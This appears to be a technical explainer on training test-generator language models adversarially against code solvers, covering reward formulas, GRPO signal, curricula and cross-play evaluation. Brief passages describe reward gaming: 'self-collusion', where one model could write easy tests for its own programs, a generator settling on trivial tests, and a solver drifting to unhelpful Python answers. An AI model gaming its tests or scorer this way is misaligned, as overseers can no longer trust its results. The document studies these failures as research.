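# How adversarially trained test generators change: difficulty, targeting, diversity and loss of pressure on the solver

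## How a test generator is trained against a solver

Language models learn to write computer programs partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The method depends heavily on the tests, but good tests are hard to produce, and a program can pass a handful of them and still be wrong. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have only three to five tests per problem.

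Several research groups have trained one language model, the test generator, to write tests for programs written by another, the solver. The solver earns reward for passing tests, and the generator earns reward when the solver fails them. If both keep improving, the tests should get harder as the solver gets better, without anyone setting their difficulty in advance. The experiments so far mostly use small open models, with a few billion parameters, on short programming exercises.

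### One pass through the loop

In a simple invented problem, a program receives a list of whole numbers containing at least two different values and must return the second-largest value, counting repeats once. For [1, 2, 3] the answer is 2, and for [7, 7, 4] it is 4. The problem comes with a reference solution, which is a program that the researchers assume is correct. This one removes duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers in ascending order and returns the second-to-last number.

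The solver goes first and samples eight programs. Suppose two of them correctly remove the duplicates, while the other six only sort the list and return the second-to-last number. On [7, 7, 4], those six return 7 instead of 4.

Next the generator writes test cases. A test case is an input together with the output that a correct program must return. Say it writes four:

- [1, 2, 3] should give 2
- [7, 7, 4] should give 4
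- [9, 9, 5] should give 9
- [5, 5] should give 5

The training system now runs each input through the reference solution. The expected outputs of the first two tests match the reference's. The third test has the wrong expected output, since the reference returns 5. The fourth breaks the problem's rule about two different values, and the reference crashes on it. Only the first two tests are valid, because a valid test has to run, meet the problem's constraints and have the correct expected output.

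Systems differ in how they handle a test like the third, whose expected output is wrong. Wang and colleagues replace the wrong output with the reference's and keep the test, though the generator still loses credit for the error. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) discards such tests. In *ACE* (2026), one model acts as both generator and solver, and as generator it writes only inputs, without expected outputs. The system drops any input on which every candidate program fails, because such inputs have tended to be invalid. This rule also removes valid inputs that defeat all of the solver's programs, since the system can't distinguish them from invalid ones.

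Then the system runs the solver's programs on the surviving tests and assigns rewards. Two programs pass both tests and six pass only one, so if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the two get 1 each and the six get 0.5 each. The generator's reward depends on how many programs fail at least one of its tests. Lee and colleagues give an example with five test cases and six programs. The reference solution accepts three of the tests, and four programs fail at least one of those three, so the generator scores 4/6, or 0.667. On the invented problem it would score 6/8. Both groups also reward the generator for validity, since otherwise it could submit many broken tests with little penalty.

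Finally, both models learn from their rewards. Wang and colleagues update both at every step. Lee and colleagues alternate, training the generator for a while against a fixed solver and then the solver against the generator. In *Code-A1*, the solver writes eight programs per problem and the generator writes eight sets of five tests for each program, which makes 320 tests for one problem in one step.

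All of this depends on the reference solution, and agreement with a reference is a weaker standard than correctness. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), uses sorting as an example. If the task doesn't specify how to order tied items, a test that requires one particular order will reject correct programs that order ties differently. The reference may also have a bug.

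### Difficulty, blind spots and mutation score

The solve rate of a test is the fraction of a solver's attempts that pass it. In the example, the solve rate is 100% on [1, 2, 3] and 25% on [7, 7, 4]. A test's difficulty is one minus its solve rate, so it depends on the solver. The second test has a difficulty of 0.75 for this solver but zero for one that always removes duplicates, since that solver would pass it every time.

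The example solver systematically fails on lists whose largest number repeats. A class of inputs like this is called a blind spot. The test [7, 7, 4] is a targeted test for the six faulty programs because they fail it due to one specific flaw, while equally able programs without the flaw pass. A list of ten million numbers might also make most of the programs fail, by exceeding the time limit, but it would not reveal the problem with duplicates.

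Mutation score measures a set of tests without involving the solver. Someone makes small deliberate changes to a correct program and counts the share of the altered programs that the tests detect. Suppose the correct program removes duplicates from a list, sorts it and returns the second number from the end. One altered version returns the third number from the end, and another skips the removal of duplicates. The test [1, 2, 3] detects the first and misses the second, for a mutation score of 50%. Adding [7, 7, 4] brings it to 100%. The score measures how well the tests find planted faults, which may not resemble the faults a particular solver makes. A generator can also score well with a few sharp tests among many invalid ones, so Wang and colleagues multiply the score by the share of tests that are valid.

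### What the generator can see

A black-box generator writes tests from the problem statement alone, while a white-box generator also reads the solver's program. *Code-A1* is white-box, and its prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", whether or not it has a bug. Wang and colleagues keep the generator and solver as separate models because of a risk they call self-collusion, in which a single model that could read its own programs might learn to write easy tests for them and collect the reward for passing.

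White-box generation makes the solver's rewards a little harder to compare. Each program gets its own tests, so two programs with the same flaw can earn different rewards if one happens to get tests that are better at exposing it. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by also running programs on stored tests that the solver failed earlier.

Lee and colleagues use black-box generation, but the solver's habits can still shape what their generator writes, because the generator's reward during training comes from the solver's programs. This is a good example of why Liang and colleagues insist on recording what a model has access to in training separately from what it has access to in use.

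### GRPO, and groups that teach nothing

Both *Code-A1* and the system of Lee and colleagues update their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same task and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

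With the simplest possible reward, each of the eight programs gets 1 if it passes every valid test and 0 otherwise. Two programs get 1 and six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. These advantages shift the solver towards removing duplicates.

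Suppose the generator had written only [1, 2, 3]. All eight programs pass, so the mean reward is 1 and every reward minus the mean is zero. The solver learns nothing from the problem, although six of its eight programs are wrong. The same happens when all eight fail.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the arithmetic for pass/fail rewards. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the update is the average difference between the successful and failed attempts, scaled by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For eight attempts that factor is 0.5 when they split evenly, 0.33 when only one succeeds, and zero when they all agree. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the whole group agrees is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, this gives:

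| Chance that one attempt passes | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% |

These extremes are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight. At a group size of 64, 17% would still give none. The model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all or none of its recorded attempts, and extra attempts probably wouldn't help on those.

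The problem grows as the solver improves. In *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the share of problems on which every attempt was correct kept rising during training. *DAPO* therefore keeps sampling problems and discards the unanimous groups until the batch is full. This step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points. But a filter can only select mixed groups that already exist. When all eight programs pass, an adversarial generator can create a mixed group by finding a test that only some of them pass, such as [7, 7, 4] in the example.

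Real rewards in these systems are usually fractions, such as the share of tests passed, so exact ties are rarer than with pass/fail marks, though eight identical fractions still produce no signal. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the gap between rewards cancels out, and a trivial or accidental difference can produce a full-sized update. For example, one answer at 0.52 among seven at 0.50 gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as one success among seven failures.

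The generator faces a similar difficulty. In *Code-A1*, its group consists of eight sets of tests for one program. If that program is correct, no valid test can make it fail, so all eight sets earn the same adversarial reward and can differ only in validity. The generator then learns only to write valid tests, not to find bugs. Wang and colleagues reduce this difficulty by updating the generator on only one program per coding problem, the one whose eight sets of tests had the most widely spread rewards.

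### Two other kinds of adversarial training

The term "adversarial training" predates its use for test generators, and it has a different meaning in image recognition. There, an adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that its correct label stays the same, but the classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training includes such images in the training data. The attacker is usually a fixed search procedure that learns nothing from one attack to the next. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the classifier's error, and more repetitions make the attack stronger. The attack needs no reference solution because the original label still applies. "White-box" also has a different meaning in this field, where it describes an attacker who knows the classifier's internal parameters.

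Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, wrote a rule for making attacks stronger during training. They thought that classifiers trained on strong attacks from the start were overfitting to those attacks. So they began with unaltered images and added one iteration to the attack whenever accuracy on held-out images had not improved for ten passes through the data, up to a preset maximum.

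The schedule alone shortened training but did not make the classifier more robust, because the classifier lost its resistance to weak attacks as it trained on strong ones. Cai and colleagues fixed this by mixing attacks of every earlier strength into each batch. They also rounded the pixel values to a coarser scale. The full method reached 69% accuracy under the worst attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 46% for the previous best approach.

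The other source of confusion is generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these, one network learns to imitate real images while a second tries to tell its images from the real ones. A test generator is rewarded for causing failures and has no data to imitate. If anything, the solver has the image generator's role and the test generator acts as the judge. In the system of Lee and colleagues, for example, the solver learns to write programs that the tests cannot distinguish from the reference solution.

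### The claim about emerging difficulty

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues expect competition between the two models to produce a "natural curriculum" without a ladder like the one Cai and colleagues built. They report seeing such a curriculum, in which the generator "evolves from generic inputs to targeted adversarial attacks that probe implementation-specific vulnerabilities".

The claim that the generator learns the weaknesses of its particular solver is illustrated with a single problem, threeSum, which asks for all the distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. After training, the generator writes lists full of repeated numbers, and on some of these the solver's program reports the same triplet more than once. This is consistent with the claim, but repeated numbers are a well-known source of mistakes in this kind of exercise. The generator could have learned to write them because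 they cause errors in programs generally, without learning anything specific to this solver.

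## What counts as an emergent curriculum, and why one might appear

Other researchers besides Wang and colleagues also use the word "curriculum". *ATGen*, by Li and colleagues, describes a training loop for a test generator that "creates a curriculum of increasing difficulty". *ACEvo*, by Duan, Liu and colleagues, uses the phrase "emergent curriculum" for a system without gradient-based training, in which language models repeatedly rewrite two sets of programs, one that generates routing problems and one that solves them. These processes are quite different, and the claim that either produces a curriculum has to be made more specific before anyone can check it, because readers can easily take the word to mean only that later tests look harder than earlier ones.

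### Three conditions

Under a reasonable definition, a curriculum is emergent if the tests get harder for a fixed solver, the increase in difficulty follows the progress of the solver being trained, and that solver can still learn from the tests.

Difficulty has to be measured with a fixed solver because it is one minus the solve rate, which depends on both the tests and the solver, and adversarial training changes both. If the solver fails 40% of the tests at the start of training and 40% at the end, both models may have improved a lot, or neither may have changed. Running the early and late tests on one saved copy of the solver distinguishes the two cases.

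Whether tests appear to get harder or easier can depend on which saved copy of the solver is used to measure them. In the second-largest-number problem, suppose that training removes the flaw with duplicates but introduces another. The new programs scan the list and track the two largest values seen so far, starting both at zero. On [−5, −2, −9] they return 0 instead of −5. The old faulty programs, which only sorted the list, return the correct answer. So the new test has a difficulty of 1 for the new programs and 0 for the old ones. The generator has kept up with the solver, but its tests would appear to get easier when measured on a saved copy from early in training. A generator could keep moving from one flaw to the next indefinitely without its tests becoming harder in any general sense.

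The rise in difficulty also has to follow the solver's progress, because a generator trained against a solver that never changes can still improve, and its tests would then get harder without the solver learning anything. Finally, difficulty alone is easy to achieve. A test that every program fails has the highest possible difficulty, but under GRPO it contributes nothing to the solver's training because it lowers every program's reward equally.

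These conditions describe the curriculum. Calling it "emergent" adds the claim that training the two models produced the rise and nobody programmed it.

### Schedules and filters can look the same

Cai and colleagues trained an image classifier on a schedule that strengthened the attacks whenever the classifier stopped improving. This schedule would arguably meet all three conditions, but people wrote the rule and chose the sequence of attack strengths.

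*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler schedule. In one experiment, an adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited the adversary's force to a tenth of the robot's strength at first and raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. Because of this schedule, difficulty would rise over those rounds whatever the adversary had learned.

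Filtering a fixed pool is harder to tell apart from an emergent curriculum. For example, a rule might drop any of 1,000 programming problems that the solver always gets right. As the solver improves, the easy problems disappear, so the remaining ones are harder on average for a saved early copy of the solver. If the rule also drops problems that the solver always gets wrong, the solver can still learn from the rest. All this happens without a generator. But a filter can't write new problems, so the pool eventually runs out of useful ones.

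Some systems both train the question writer and filter its output. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a trained question writer produces a pool of candidates, and a separate step filters the pool before the solver trains on it. If the filtered questions get harder, the filter alone might be the cause. Measuring difficulty before filtering would show whether the writer's questions were also getting harder.

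### Alice and Bob

The idea of a curriculum without a schedule goes back at least to Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues' *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). They trained two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob. Alice moves around an environment, changes things in it, and stops. Bob must then either repeat what Alice did or undo it. Alice has just done the task, so Bob's version is possible as long as the environment can be reset or reversed.

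Bob's reward is −γ*t*_B, where *t*_B is the time Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A), where *t*_A is the time Alice took. If Bob fails, *t*_B counts as all the time that was left in the episode. With a limit of 30 steps and γ set to 1, the rewards look like this:

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | finishes in 4 steps | 0 |
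| 4 | finishes in 10 steps | 6 |
| 4 | fails | 22 |
| 12 | fails | 6 |

When Bob fails, Alice earns 30 − 2*t*_A, down to a minimum of zero. She therefore earns much more by defeating Bob with a short task than with a long one, and her best strategy is to find the simplest tasks that he can't complete. Bob is also most likely to learn these tasks next. The code-testing rewards described below don't favor simple tests, so a generator earns the same for defeating a program with [7, 7, 4] as with a very long, convoluted list.

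Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried the scheme in a hallway with 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but held it back later, because Bob never practised long trips. The trained Alice set easy tasks first and harder ones later.

They also argued that the process should end with Bob taking the fastest route on every possible task. Suppose neither agent can improve unless the other changes. Then Alice must be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve by copying the faster route. Bob also can't be slow on any task. If Alice sometimes set that task, Bob could improve, and if Alice never set it, Alice could start setting it and earn a reward.

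The argument covers small, deterministic environments in which each agent can store a separate choice for every situation, and it doesn't show that training reaches this end point. Other researchers argued that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour that is unlikely in practice. The end point is even harder to reach for programs, because the generator would have to be able to find any input on which the solver still fails.

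### The argument for test generators

The same reasoning, applied to tests and programs, needs four premises:

1. Once the solver passes a test, that test stops earning reward for the generator.
2. The generator can find other tests that the solver fails.
3. Those tests are valid.
4. The solver can learn to pass them.

If all four hold, the generator has to keep finding new tests and the solver keeps learning. As the example with negative numbers showed, this only produces new tests that defeat the current solver. For tests to become harder in general, the solver must also keep its old skills. Each new test must then defeat a solver with fewer flaws than before, and the tests it still fails should tend to be hard for most programs.

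The premise about old tests seems to hold almost automatically. A test such as [7, 7, 4] earns a high reward when six of eight programs fail it, and earns nothing once all eight handle duplicates. But this depends on the solver learning. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained an attacker to design enemy units in a grid game against four defenders. When the defenders were also learning, the attacker approached from opposite sides in 94% of episodes and shielded one unit behind another in 98%. Against defenders that acted at random, it did so in 14% and 21%. The comparison is a bit unfair, since episodes against random defenders lasted 14 steps on average instead of 83, which left less time for tactics. Still, it is plausible that crude attacks kept winning against the random defenders, so training did not push the attacker towards anything else.

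The same premise fails if the solver forgets. If it learns to handle negative numbers but loses its fix for duplicates, [7, 7, 4] earns reward again, and the generator can cycle through the same tests. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with the Mistake Book, a store of previously failed tests for each problem that they use when scoring new programs. A reward for validity can also keep the generator producing old tests, because a valid test stays valid however many programs pass it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded validity alone, their generator settled on trivial tests.

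I think the premise that the generator can find new failures is the shakiest of the four.

GRPO can only reinforce tests that the generator samples, so when an old test stops earning reward, the generator has to produce a harder one by chance before training can reinforce it. If 1% of the generator's test sets expose the remaining flaw, a group of eight sets has about an 8% chance of including one that does. That chance shrinks as solvers improve. *ACE* reports this problem in earlier systems, where the generated tests increasingly confirmed that programs were correct and stopped exposing the remaining failures.

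Tests become harder to keep valid as they get more difficult. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found this trade-off in models with no special training. Tests written without the aim of breaking the program often failed to trigger an error. When the prompt asked for tests that would break a faulty program, the models triggered more errors but also stated the wrong output more often. A reference solution can correct those outputs, as it does in *Code-A1*, but many tasks don't have one.

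Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained a model on open-ended instructions that it wrote for itself, with another model scoring the answers. In some runs, the self-play eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The researchers added a score for the quality of the exchange to the rewards of both the instruction writer and the solver, and found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

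The last premise fails when valid tests are too hard. In the hopping-robot experiment of Dennis and colleagues, an adversary rewarded only for the robot's failures drove the robot's score to zero once the limit on the adversary's force reached its maximum, and the score stayed there. The solver may also have a ceiling that no choice of tests can raise. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, argue that this kind of training can't produce solutions that the original model had no chance of producing. In practice, the concern is solutions that are possible but so rare that the solver never samples one.

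### What different rewards pay for

Researchers can design the generator's reward to help some of these premises hold. The simplest reward is one minus the solve rate. Kuba and colleagues start from the negative of the solver's average score, which is equivalent because training subtracts the average reward, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Under either rule, a test gets the highest reward when the solver never passes it.

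In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes small coding puzzles and solves them, and a Python interpreter supplies the correct answers. The puzzle writer earns one minus the solve rate, so it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds. The paper changed the rule so that the puzzle writer also earns nothing if the solver always fails.

Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards puzzles of moderate difficulty the most, which is fair on average if the solver makes eight attempts. The formula gives the highest reward to the lowest measured solve rate above zero, which is then one in eight. But the measured rate is noisy, and very hard puzzles usually produce no successes and so get no reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward over *n* attempts is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This peaks at a success probability of about 26% for eight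 attempts and about 6% for 64. Measuring the solve rate more precisely with more attempts therefore pushes the puzzle writer towards harder puzzles.

Another approach aims directly for questions of medium difficulty. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a question writer and a solver in turns, freezing one while the other learns. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the question writer's reward as 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, which is highest when *p* is one half. If *p* were the solve rate, this would suit GRPO well, because Bay and Yearick's factor for the size of the solver's update also peaks when half the attempts succeed. Chae and colleagues added such a rule to Absolute Zero, using checked answers, but it slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

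In R-Zero itself, however, *p* is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose the solver gets a question wrong in all eight attempts. If four attempts give the same wrong answer and the other four are scattered, *p* is 0.5 and the reward is at its maximum. If all eight give the same wrong answer, *p* is 1 and the reward is zero. A blind spot can look like this second case, so the reward is poorly suited to finding systematic errors, even if it helps find questions about which the solver is uncertain.

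R-Zero also penalises repetition. According to *Learning What to Practice*, the system groups questions with similar wording and penalises each one by its group's share of the batch. If 30 of 100 questions are near-copies, each of the 30 gets a penalty of 0.3.

Dennis and colleagues took a different approach, called PAIRED, which adds a second solver. One model builds mazes, and two others try to solve them. The protagonist is the solver in training, and the antagonist is allied with the builder. The builder's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. In practice, the researchers estimated it as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. An impossible maze gives both solvers zero, so the builder gets no reward for it.

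The table below compares the rules when scores are pass/fail and the solver makes eight attempts in training. The last column is Bay and Yearick's factor, which shows how much learning signal is available for the solver's own update.

| Solve rate | One minus solve rate | Absolute Zero | Peak at one half | Regret, if the second solver ever passes | Regret, if it never passes | Solver's update factor |
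|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The main difference is in the row for a solve rate of zero. Regret gives the full reward for a test that the solver always fails, provided that the second solver can pass it. This condition rules out impossible tests, but a test that the second solver can pass may still be hopeless for the first.

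Dennis and colleagues answer this for mazes. Their solvers earn more for finishing quickly, so the antagonist scores higher on easy mazes, and the builder does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. Alice has the same incentive. It disappears if a test is only passed or failed, as it usually is for programs, because a pass is worth 1 whether the test was easy or hard.

In the maze experiments, regret seemed to produce a curriculum. The mazes started with short routes and few obstacles and became more complex, and the agents learned to solve longer ones. PAIRED's agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth that was not part of training in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against a builder that only minimised their score and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. On another hand-designed maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

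In programming, a reference solution can largely replace the antagonist. It passes every valid test by definition, so its score is always 1 and regret measured against it is one minus the solve rate. The reference guarantees that some program can pass the test, but not that the solver is close to writing one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses a group of solvers and extends the R-Zero formula with a reward for questions on which they disagree.

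### Counting detected programs

Lee and colleagues use the term "discrimination reward" for the share of programs that fail at least one valid test (0.667 in their example). This is the one-minus rule applied to a set of tests, where a program counts as a success only if it passes them all. Catching a program with five tests earns the same reward as catching it with one, so the generator has an incentive to write tests that catch different programs, as long as the programs have different flaws.

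The equation printed in the paper doesn't match this description. For each program *C*, it computes

1 − ∏ (1 − Pass(*C*, *T*))^Pass(*C**, *T*)

where the product runs over the tests *T*, *C** is the reference solution, and Pass is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The exponent removes invalid tests, since anything to the power of zero counts as 1 here. But for a valid test that the program passes, the term in brackets is zero, which makes the whole product zero and the result 1. The equation therefore counts programs that pass at least one valid test. On the second-largest-number problem, all eight programs pass [1, 2, 3], so the generator would earn a perfect score for a test that detects nothing.

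This is very likely a misprint, because both the written definition and the worked figure count failures. Replacing 1 − Pass(*C*, *T*) with Pass(*C*, *T*) fixes it and gives the tests [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7, 4] the correct score of 6/8.

Lee and colleagues combine this with a validity reward, using weights of λ and 1 − λ. The validity reward is the number of valid tests divided by the number of tests written or a preset minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum were ten, a generator that wrote one safe, trivial test would get 0.1 for validity instead of 1.

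### A comparison with past failures that cancels out

Wang and colleagues designed a reward that seems closer to the idea of a curriculum, because it compares new tests with old ones. Let *V* be the share of a test set that is valid, *P* the share of its tests that the solver's program passes, and *H* the share of the stored tests in the Mistake Book that the same program passes. If the Mistake Book has tests for the problem, the generator's reward is

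*R* = α*V* + (1 − α)(*H* − *P* + 1)/2

and if it has none, the reward is

*R* = α*V* + (1 − α)(1 − *P*)

with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The reward is higher when the program does worse on the new tests than on the old ones. Wang and colleagues present this as a reward for exposing defects that the earlier tests missed.

However, GRPO compares rewards only within a group, which here is the eight test sets written for one program. All eight share the same stored tests as well, so *H* is the same for all of them. Writing V̄ and P̄ for the group averages, the difference between one set's reward and the group's average reward is

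α(*V* − V̄) − (1 − α)(*P* − P̄)/2

and *H* has vanished. The comparison with past failures has no effect on which tests training favours. All that remains of it is the division by two, which halves the weight on difficulty.

A numerical example makes this easier to see. Say the generator writes two sets of five tests for one program. In set A, all five expected outputs are correct and the program passes four tests. In set B, only three of the outputs are correct, but the program passes just two tests after the system has corrected the others. The rewards are:

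| Program's record on stored tests | Set A | Set B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.1 |
| Passes 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No stored tests | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The program's record raises or lowers both rewards by the same amount. Having any stored tests, however, favours the easier set. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, using the Mistake Book with α at 0.5 is equivalent to using the simpler reward with α at 2/3.

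*H* also doesn't affect which groups are chosen for training, because that choice depends on the spread of rewards, and adding the same number to every reward in a group doesn't change the spread. *H* would no longer cancel if Wang and colleagues pooled the test sets for different programs before subtracting the average. Even then, *H* would reward a test set for being paired with a program that did well on old tests, which provides little information about the new tests.

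The timing of the Mistake Book fits poorly with the curriculum argument. The book is filled during the first pass through the training problems and is used from step 38 of 111. From then on, the generator has less incentive to write difficult tests, relative to valid ones, for every problem with a stored failure. Any pressure towards harder tests has to come from *P*, the program's pass rate on the new tests, as it does under the plain one-minus rule.

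An experiment in the same paper fits this reading. When Wang and colleagues removed the Mistake Book from their smallest model's training, the generator's combined score for validity and fault detection fell only slightly, from 7.14 to 6.99. The solver's score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. The solver's reward also includes *H*, which does not cancel there because the solver's group contains eight programs with different records on the stored tests.

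## How to tell whether the tests are getting harder

During adversarial training, the system constantly computes how many of the solver's programs fail the generator's latest tests, because the generator's reward depends on this failure rate. Researchers can therefore plot it without running more tests. But the plot alone can't show whether the tests are getting harder, because the solver is changing too.

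### One flat line, several explanations

A solver failure rate that stays at 40% could equally mean that the solver and generator are both improving or that neither is. It could also mean that they are cycling, with the solver forgetting old fixes and the generator returning to old tests. A change in the failure rate is no easier to interpret, since a rise could mean that the tests got harder or that the solver got worse.

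Researchers who evolve competing programs and robots have long called this problem the Red Queen effect. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains that an individual's score against evolving opponents does not directly measure its ability. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes an experiment with robots evolved as predators and prey. The experiment found that competition doesn't guarantee steady improvement, because the populations can cycle between strategies. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) warns that the gains can be temporary and swing back and forth instead of adding up.

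### The cross-play matrix

The remedy is to save copies of both models at several points in training and run every generator's tests against every solver. The result is a cross-play matrix. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of the solver's programs that fail:

| Tests written by | Early solver | Middle solver | Late solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early generator | **40%** | 25% | 10% |
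| Middle generator | 55% | **40%** | 25% |
| Late generator | 70% | 55% | **40%** |

The training curve shows only the diagonal cells, in bold, where the failure rate is flat. Within each column, the solver is fixed and the failure rate rises from top to bottom, so the tests are getting harder. Within each row, the tests are fixed and the failure rate falls from left to right, so the solver is improving. If neither model had learned anything, all nine cells would be 40%.

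Cycling gives another pattern. Suppose the early and late solvers mishandle duplicates, the middle solver mishandles negative numbers, and each generator has learned to exploit the flaw of its own time:

| Tests written by | Early solver | Middle solver | Late solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early generator | **40%** | 10% | 40% |
| Middle generator | 10% | **40%** | 10% |
| Late generator | 40% | 10% | **40%** |

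The diagonal is the same as before, but the late tests are no harder than the early ones for any of the solvers.

The matrix also shows how much each model contributed to a change in the training curve. Write *D*(*g*, *s*) for the failure rate of solver *s* on the tests of generator *g*. Between the early point (1) and the middle point (2), the change along the diagonal is

*D*(2, 2) − *D*(1, 1) = [*D*(1, 2) − *D*(1, 1)] + [*D*(2, 2) − *D*(1, 2)]

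Only the solver changes in the first bracket, and only the generator changes in the second. In the example of mutual progress, the brackets equal −15 and +15 points. Replacing the generator first, by going through *D*(2, 1), gives +15 and then −15, so the new tests are 15 points harder in either order.

In the cycling example, the interpretation of the results depends on whether the solver or the generator is replaced first. Replacing the solver first gives −30 and then +30 points, as if the solver had improved and the generator had caught up. Replacing the generator first also gives −30 and then +30, but here the −30 means the new tests are easier for the old solver, and the +30 means the new solver does worse on them than the old one. An experiment that follows only one order can therefore make cycling look like progress.

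### Holding something still

Ten saved copies of each model would need 100 pairings, but part of the matrix is often enough. The simplest choice is to run all the generators' tests on one fixed reference solver, which fills a single column. The 2015 review describes a version of this for poker, where researchers added fixed, hand-written strategies to the set of opponents. But once a reference solver fails nearly every test, its failure rate can't rise much further, even if the tests get harder. Using both a weak solver and a strong one covers a wider range of difficulty.

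Running the solver on a frozen bank of tests measures its progress, which helps to establish whether a rise in difficulty follows that progress. The bank has to stay out of training, or the solver may learn its contents. Evolutionary researchers had a related problem when they kept old opponents in the competition to prevent cycling. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* says this can make beating the old opponents more and more important, and beating the current ones less so.

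Opponents from outside the training run provide a further check. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* recommends using opponents that evolved in a separate run of the same experiment, much like a validation set. For test generators, Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the generator and trying it on new tasks, independently collected faulty programs, and programs from other model families. A generator that has only learned patterns specific to the solver it trained with should do worse on these.

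Comparisons also have to use test sets of similar size. Suppose each test detects a faulty program 10% of the time, independently of the others. Five tests then detect 41% of the faulty programs and twelve detect 72%, even though the individual tests are no harder.

Finally, researchers can train the two models in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The training curve then follows a row or a column of the matrix. UTRL, a system by Lee and colleagues, works this way.

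### UTRL, round by round

UTRL's generator and solver both start from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Lee and colleagues trained them on 15,249 problems from TACO, a collection of competitive programming tasks, each with a reference solution. The generator's prompt asks for twelve tests per problem. Its discrimination reward, the share of the solver's programs that fail at least one valid test, comes from eight programs per problem. The paper reports this reward on separate evaluation tasks:

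| Stage | Model being trained | Discrimination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | Generator, 50 steps | Rises by about 0.02, then levels off |
| Between rounds | Solver, 330 steps | Falls from 0.626 to 0.375 |
| Round two | Generator, 170 steps | Rises from 0.375 to 0.447 |
| Round three | Generator | No notable improvement |

The generator's tests detected 62.6% of the old solver's programs but only 37.5% of the new solver's. Because the generator did not change between rounds, this fall is evidence about the solver.

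Accuracy figures from the same paper suggest that only part of this fall came from the solver writing more correct programs. About 7% to 8% of Qwen3-4B's programs passed all of the benchmark's own tests before training, and 15.3% did after. If these figures apply to the same tasks as the discrimination reward, roughly 92% of the programs were wrong before training and 85% after, and the generator's tests detected about 68% of the wrong programs before training but only 44% after. Some of the new wrong programs were probably closer to correct, and others may have passed only because the solver had learned what this generator tends to test, but the discrimination reward can't distinguish between these explanations.

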